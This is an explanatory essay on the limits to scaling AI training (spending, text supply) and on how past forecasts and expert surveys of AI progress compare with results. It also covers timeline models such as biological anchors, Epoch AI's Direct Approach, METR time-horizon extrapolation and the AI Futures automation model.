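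Nesov puts the cost of a leading training system at $4 to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 to $28 billion in 2026. At the same growth rate, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is slightly more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on everything in 2026. Nesov concludes that funding will stop growing at this pace by about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

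Money seems a more serious limit than power or chips. Although companies can plan around delays in getting power, they can't keep increasing their spending several times faster than their customers do.

### The stock of human text

The largest disclosed datasets of 2025 had 36 to 40 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as GPT-3's. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. That estimate depends heavily on what counts as good. Epoch AI's range for the web alone runs from 100 trillion tokens in existing collections to a high estimate of 2 quadrillion by Villalobos and colleagues (2024).

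The amount of text a training run needs depends on the model's design. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use about 820 trillion tokens. Nesov argues the real need is larger. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3, and a mixture-of-experts model that uses only one in 32 of its parameters for each token needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the same run would use about 2,800 trillion tokens.

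Labs can train a model on the same text more than once. In a 2023 experiment that Nesov cites, up to about five passes worked nearly as well as new text, and up to 15 still helped somewhat. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about three passes at the lower ratio and nine at the higher one. So text is not an absolute barrier this decade, but repeating it may already give poorer returns at that scale. One reader of Nesov's essay objected that the experiment used fewer than a trillion tokens, and that very large datasets may already repeat the same ideas in different words, in which case extra passes would help less.

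Images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, in Epoch AI's central estimate, though nobody knows how much they would improve reasoning. Models can also write new training data. Suppose a lab wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. It has the current model write out its reasoning, which takes ten times as much compute per answer and raises the quality to about the level of the larger model. By Epoch AI's estimate, producing the data this way takes about as much compute as the training run, doubling the total. At the current rate of compute growth, that would delay the lab by only five months.

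It is less certain that the data would be good enough. Like reinforcement learning, the method is most promising where a program can check the results. Elsewhere, a model trained on its predecessor's unfiltered mistakes may get worse.

### Tenfold increases left by the end of 2030

This projection assumes that the largest run at the end of 2026 uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as Grok 4 did, and that chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year over the remaining four years. If the growth in spending halves, spending takes two years, rather than one, to grow 3.5-fold.

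| Spending on the largest run | Compute growth per year | Tenfold increases by end of 2030 | Largest run (operations) | Years to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5× a year | 5.2× | 2.9 | 4 × 10²⁹ | 4 |
| Grows half as fast (1.9× a year) | 2.8× | 1.8 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 6.4 |
| Stops growing | 1.5× | 0.7 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 16.6 |

Halving the growth in spending slows the growth in compute by a bit less than 40%, because better chips also contribute to compute growth. If a lab has secretly trained a larger model, the run sizes in the table are too low, but the number of tenfold increases stays the same.

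The first row ends at twice what Epoch AI thought feasible in 2024, and its largest run would cost 150 times as much as today's. The second row looks more likely for the later years. Its 1.9-fold growth is close to the 84% rise in the four companies' capital spending, so labs could keep to that row without taking a larger share of that spending each year.

Nesov's forecast for the years after 2029 resembles the last row. Nesov estimates that the computing power of the leading training system grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If growth then slowed to 1.4 times a year, the rate that better chips provide without more money, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. A commenter on the essay thought 1.56 times a year more likely, because chip factories would keep expanding and Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink. That would shorten the wait to about 17 years. Nesov replied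 that removing those margins altogether would save less than three years.

### Forecasts that assume constant trends

Many forecasts extend a line on a chart of ability against time. The slope of that line depends on how fast inputs grow, so progress slows if spending grows more slowly, even if each tenfold increase in compute brings as much improvement as before. Suppose a forecaster thinks an ability needs 2.9 more tenfold increases in compute and expects it at the end of 2030. If spending growth halves, the date moves to 2033, and if spending stops growing, it moves to 2043. An ability that needs only one more tenfold increase would slip by less than a year in the first case and by about four and a half years in the second.

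A slowdown therefore changes how a forecast spreads probability across years, as well as its median. If compute grows quickly until about 2029 and slowly afterwards, the chance of reaching general intelligence in any given year should be higher before the slowdown than after it. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2030 shouldn't assume that most of the other 50% falls in the few years after that.

These dates are based on compute alone. Better algorithms would soften the slowdown, although the largest past gains from algorithms appeared only in large training runs, and labs need compute to search for better ones. Progress would also slow later than compute does, because labs take time to learn how to use the compute they already have. Another commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. So an unbroken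 trend in test scores in 2030 would be weak evidence that the slowdown in compute didn't matter.

Progress could also run ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists automated AI research among the most credible reasons the trend might change, along with investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy. If AI systems did much of the work of finding better algorithms, progress could speed up even if spending stayed flat.

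## Forecasts and expert surveys checked against results

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on several benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. The benchmarks included MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematics students in the US.

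The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports that Hypermind forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and that it reached 68%. They missed by more on MATH. The best score was about 7% when the test came out. The forecasters expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but Google's Minerva model scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and thought that most other researchers expected even less.

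*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. Its conclusion that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just scale, was partly right. A commenter on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, notes that the only results available in 2021 came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 without a chain of thought. Minerva wrote out its working and took a majority vote over many attempts. The forecasters therefore missed a new way of using a large model as well as the effect of its size.

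Hypermind's interface capped how wide a forecast could be, which may have made the miss look worse than it was. One participant guessed there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have covered the MMLU result, but thought the MATH result would very likely still have fallen outside it. The forecasters were too optimistic on one question, about how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

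Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for mid-2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. A result at the 50th percentile would have matched the median forecast exactly. Two questions are a tiny sample, but they suggest that a forecaster could correct the error of 2021 within a year.

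### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how participants worked in teams for four months, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

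The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI outcomes that later occurred. The institute has scored the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
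| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Domain experts may expect their own technology to advance quickly, which would explain why their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

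Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

The tournament question most relevant to scaling was how much the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost. Both groups expected only $100 to $180 million. Grok 4's run in 2025 used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's, which cost about $5 million. Even if compute had become twenty times cheaper in between, Grok 4's run would have cost $400 million, five years before the forecast date. Anyone who expected such small runs could hardly have expected much from scale. According to a comment on Planned Obsolescence's post by a reader of the tournament's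 full report, experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, which made their forecast less accurate.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had also bet on whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In an exchange that began in late 2021, Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought the event unlikely. He had given the result only about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the bet does little to settle their wider disagreement about how suddenly AI will progress.

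### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024, 421 readers of the website AI Digest answered its survey asking them to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had no more than five years of experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores their answers.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given with the question | Median forecast | Result |
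|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
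| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021, partly because of the survey's timing. The later values for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are from OpenAI's o3, whose results came out while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3's FrontierMath score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before its results came out, and 2025 had not yet begun. The overall median looks accurate largely because many people answered after o3's results came out.

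The survey's starting point for the revenue forecast was outdated because its OpenAI figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the actual total at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that baseline, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The respondents were more confident in AI than almost anyone, yet as a group they underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

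### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly questions put to 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. Repeating questions to the same people shows how their views change, which one-off surveys can't do.

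Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's latest survey wave on timelines, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks, at 80% success, by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so nearly all the growth they had expected by December had already happened.

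The panel still expects AGI to be decades away. The definition requires a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. In the 2022 tournament, they had expected a weaker kind of advanced AI in 2060, fourteen years later than the experts did.

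In LEAP's AGI question, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has, so an answer is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report over a similar problem on another question. The report had presented a forecast of panelists' answers as a plain probability, and readers discuss the correction in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

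The broadest recent comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which checks about 18 months of progress against forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, AI company leaders and Todd himself. The forecasts come from LEAP, public statements, a survey of researchers and an article Todd published in March 2025. Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

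By this account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and researchers somewhat less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and they were off by a little. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most panelists did, but AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

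Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. Todd also misread low scores. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a tiny rise near zero can signal a large one soon.

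The comparison has weaknesses. Todd made some of the forecasts and also judged them, and the predictions in the March 2025 article were informal. Only five of Todd's formal forecasts are scored. Three of the results fell inside the stated interval, and two came much earlier than forecast. Company leaders' statements are often too vague to score.

Todd also scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. A forecast that is too slow can fail as soon as a model passes the predicted score, but one that is too fast can't fail until its deadline. Early scoring is therefore biased toward finding forecasts that were too slow. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue, for example, may turn out to be too high, but it can't be counted as a miss yet. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same bias because it scores its author's January predictions five months early. Its forecast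 for METR's time horizon was clearly too low by March. The bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it makes any count of who was too slow less reliable.

In 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match people at forecasting, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). "Parity" here means that the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so humans may still have a small lead. Even so, Cowen's forecast will very likely prove closer than Silver's.

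### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They calculated a pace of progress for each measure, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The average pace across categories was about 0.65.

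The authors revised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. Their later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it at 70 to 90%.

The forecast's accuracy varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Progress on METR's time horizon can be graded in two ways because the scenario's original graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the trajectory the scenario's model should have produced.

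The result also depends on how the measures are weighted. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, they got a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator. Todd notes that the scenario described the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast. So a pace below 100% shows that the scenario was too fast, but is only weak evidence that their full forecasts were too.

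Some forecasts by company leaders have missed more clearly. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, lists three misses for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only the one about a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true.

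The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor measure of how well company leaders forecast in general. Some verdicts are also debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025, so agents had arguably started work, at least in programming. Todd's rule of thumb seems fairer: what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. That error is large for anyone planning a budget, but small compared with other people's forecasts about mathematics, which were off by decades. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

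The forecasting site Metaculus has a more balanced record. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had commissioned from 2019. Overall, the forecasts did not tend to be too high or too low, but users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Economic indicators were also slightly below forecast, though the difference could have been due to chance. An analysis from July 2021 had found weak, inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users expected faster AI progress than occurred.

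This is the best evidence that forecasters don't always underestimate AI, but it has limits. One compute question was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training language models. Prieto also points out that most of the questions closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The users' forecasts were only a little better than a guess that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely, so their lack of overall bias isn't a sign of great skill.

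### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences several times. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that the questions stayed nearly identical between surveys. Each survey asked some researchers when machines would surpass people at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

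| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The second date shifted later by 26 years and then earlier by 48. In every survey, changing the wording made far more difference than the passage of time did. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot.

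The 2047 date is an aggregate, and no respondent need have had that year in mind. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability, such as 50%. The analysts then used judgement both in fitting a smooth curve to each person's points and in combining the curves.

Answers from the 2022 tournament also shift with wording. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. That survey used a stricter definition of AGI, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, but Hadshar finds its answers inconsistent with each other. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet about 38% agreed that it would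 arise within 50 years, which is almost the same date.

The surveys also asked about specific milestones, and those forecasts can be scored. Alexander found that the 2016 respondents had done well by 2023, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median date and six later. They correctly predicted 2023 for an AI that could write a high-school history essay. The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine of their milestones came early and none late, and eight of the nine came before the respondents had given them even a 10% chance of arriving. ChatGPT achieved five of them about three months after the survey, although the respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

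The count of nine to none overstates the case, though. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander scored them in 2023. The respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done, which is stronger evidence. For example, they expected AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but it had done so in 2019.

Alexander thinks people may choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable rather than a date. If a hard but possible task always sounds about six years away, its predicted date moves back as the years pass. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved back by three years, half as far as it would have if people had kept giving the same number of years.

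Mathematics produced the largest errors. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI could prove new theorems publishable in a top journal was 2066. By 2022 it was 2037. A newer AI Impacts survey, cited by Todd, polled more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

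In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academic researchers, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Nobody can score this forecast yet, because the question gave no date and its meaning depends on what counts as a current approach. If it means pretraining alone, OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss supports the majority. If it includes reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, the question is still open, and the gains of 2026 count somewhat against the majority. The survey shows what researchers believed in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about where current methods will stop, because researchers from much the same field had just placed a Millennium Prize problem three decades away.

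### Which errors count as separate evidence

The direction of error depends more on the subject than on who made the forecast. Nearly everyone outside the AI companies underestimated progress on hard benchmarks and mathematics, as well as revenue in 2025 and 2026. Researchers overestimated progress on physical tasks. In the 2016 survey, they expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but the language models that Artificial Analysis tested in a simulated home in November 2026 couldn't load the washing machine. Forecasters also overestimated public concern. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

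The many reports of underestimated progress are far from independent, because they often use the same measures. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU. AI Digest's readers and Todd both forecast FrontierMath. METR's time horizon appears in LEAP, in Todd's comparison, in the grading of *AI 2027* and in *Hurtling through 2026*. Some reports also share data or contributors. Todd's figures come partly from LEAP, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures, helped write up the AI Digest survey.

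How much better the experts did than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament depends heavily on whether those outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities gives all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 on the experts', a ratio of about 65. If one cause drove all four, their joint chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, a ratio of less than 4. The second ratio is probably closer to the truth for the three language benchmarks, since any model that improves generally will improve on all of them. The Olympiad result depended more on later reasoning training, so it counts as a partly separate surprise.

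By that standard, the record since 2021 contains perhaps only three or four surprises. Large models performed much better when they wrote out their reasoning (2022), ChatGPT and GPT-4 did many ordinary language tasks years earlier than forecast (2022 and 2023), and reasoning training sped up progress on checkable problems (from late 2024). The many mathematical results in 2026 may be a fourth surprise or a continuation of the third. Three or four errors in the same direction are still a pattern, and a forecaster who keeps making them should expect to predict progress too late again on similar questions.

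It is much less clear that these results favour any particular date for general intelligence. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 no more accurately than those who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. A person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks don't measure most of what a job requires, and the scores so far don't show whether that person is wrong.

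## Models that turn scaling trends into dates for general intelligence

To get a date for general intelligence from a trend, a forecaster must decide what level of some measurable quantity would be enough. Forecasters have used the computation of a human brain, the loss at which a model's text passes for a person's, the length of tasks a model can finish, and the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Each choice adds an assumption that can't be derived from scaling curves.

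### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, published the biological anchors model in September 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out. It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cotra pictured an AI system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research.

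The calculation starts with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need to perform about as much, which gave a median size of roughly 10 trillion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law then gave the number of training examples, about 22 trillion. The last input is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must work on an example before it gets feedback. This is about a second of human time for next-token prediction, but might be hours for learning a difficult new skill. Multiplying these inputs gives the training compute needed with 2020 methods. Cotra then projected better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets to estimate the year someone could afford the training run.

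The table does this calculation with the middle values, six operations per parameter per token and one token per second. Cotra's starting price was one dollar per 10¹⁷ operations. If algorithms and chips each become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, the cost falls 256-fold in a decade.

| Effective horizon | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Cost in 2020 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | $13 billion | $50 million |
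| 32 seconds | 4 × 10²⁸ | $420 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 3 hours | 1.4 × 10³¹ | $140 trillion | $560 billion |

The horizon length, which nobody had measured, changes the training compute required by a factor of more than 10,000. Cotra's middle estimate was several hours, because it seemed that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would require long examples. She estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

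In 2022 Cotra raised the first figure to 35% and moved the median to about 2040. This was partly a response to surprises: progress in deep learning had not stalled, scores on some benchmarks had risen much faster than forecasters expected, and the 2020 estimate of the price of computation turned out to be nearly ten times too high. But the first reason Cotra listed was a change of target. An AI that automates most of AI research could soon produce one that automates the rest of science, so the first system to matter needn't do every remote job. It also needn't learn new skills efficiently, which allows a much shorter horizon. A large part of the ten-year move therefore came from reconsidering what the forecast was for, which Cotra could have done without any new evidence.

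The Chinchilla result pushed Cotra's forecast later, although it showed how to train a better model with the same compute, which should bring any given ability closer. This happened because the forecast sets the number of parameters from the size of the brain, and Chinchilla's rule requires more text for each parameter. Readers pointed out this oddity. It arises only if one treats the brain's size as a requirement, and the whole forecast depends on that assumption.

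The most optimistic version has already had a partial test. With the algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, the one-second row would need about 3 × 10²⁶ operations by 2025. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ that year and did not transform the world. This makes the combination of assumptions that requires the least compute less likely, but it doesn't refute the approach, because estimates of the brain's computation vary by several factors of ten.

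### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from February 2023, derives its compute requirement from the scaling law. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains it as a game in which a judge reads a text and decides whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. The better the AI, the more text the judge needs to be 90% sure. If the judge would need more than a whole scientific paper, Epoch AI considers the AI able to do the work behind the paper. The forecast depends on this inference from indistinguishable text to competence.

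The scaling law enters because loss measures how well a model predicts human text. For an ideal judge, each token adds evidence equal, on average, to the gap between the model's loss and the floor. Going from even odds to 9 to 1 takes ln 9, or about 2.2, so

tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / (loss − floor)

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the gap for Chinchilla itself is 0.156, and an ideal judge would detect the model after about 14 tokens, roughly a sentence. People are slower judges, so suppose a person needs ten times as much text as the ideal judge and a paper has 10,000 tokens. The AI must then go undetected by the ideal judge for 1,000 tokens, which requires a gap of 0.0022. If parameters and training text grow equally, reaching that gap would take about 1.5 × 10³⁴ operations under the formula, before any allowance for better algorithms.

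Epoch AI used wide ranges for the judge's slowness and the length of text required, then ruled out amounts of compute that labs had already tried. It combined the result with projections of algorithmic progress, spending and chip prices, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

In this case the surprise was an error in the data. Epoch AI's researchers found the wrong constants described earlier when they tried to reproduce the Chinchilla formula, and Convergence Analysis reports that correcting them shortens the forecast. The example above suggests why, since reaching the same gap of 0.0022 with the published constants would take about 5 × 10³⁷ operations, over 3,000 times as many as with the corrected ones. A forecast that changes this much between two fits to the same experiments extrapolates very far beyond its evidence.

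Epoch AI treats its compute requirement as an upper bound, since an AI could become good at science without writing like a scientist. In mathematics in 2026, for example, reinforcement learning rewarded models for correct proofs, not for sounding like mathematicians. I'm more doubtful that an AI that writes like a scientist would be good at science.

A fluent paper can fool a slow human judge even if its experiments never worked, so the more the model allows for slow judges, the less its threshold depends on good science.

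### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test could cover both GPT-2 and the models of 2025, so METR combined three. The easiest had 66 software steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR then fits a curve to show how each model's success rate changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

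Forecasters get a date by assuming that the time horizon will keep doubling at some rate and that a certain horizon is long enough to count as general intelligence. METR's measurements help with the first assumption but not the second. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that people were reading METR's study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when it had little bearing on AGI.

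The doubling time has been shrinking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Yet in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found that year's progress mildly disappointing because he had thought an eight-hour horizon by August was a real possibility. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Whether to use the recent rate or the older one therefore depends partly on whether reasoning training can keep producing equally large gains.

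In May 2026, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 9.3 more doublings, which is 37 months if each doubling takes four months, or 64 months if each takes 210 days.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | April 2028 | August 2029 |
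| One working year | 9.3 | June 2029 | September 2031 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | December 2029 | August 2032 |

If the required task length is one year, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 27 months. Tripling the required length moves it by only 6 to 11 months. People who disagree a good deal about the required length can therefore still get similar dates, but only if they agree on the doubling time.

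### AI that speeds up AI research

A straight extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI systems will help to build their successors. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, built its model around this possibility. The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI systems take over more of the coding and then improve at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Both speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute further. The model's results depend most on its assumption about how much faster research goes at each level of AI ability.

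An early milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this method has "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The August version added another method, based on how much AI already speeds up engineers. It extrapolates the speedup minus one (0.5 for an engineer working 1.5 times as fast) to estimate when that number will reach the required level.

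The group has changed its dates in both directions since *AI 2027*. In December 2025, its rebuilt model put full automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had. Most of the change came because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. At that time, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

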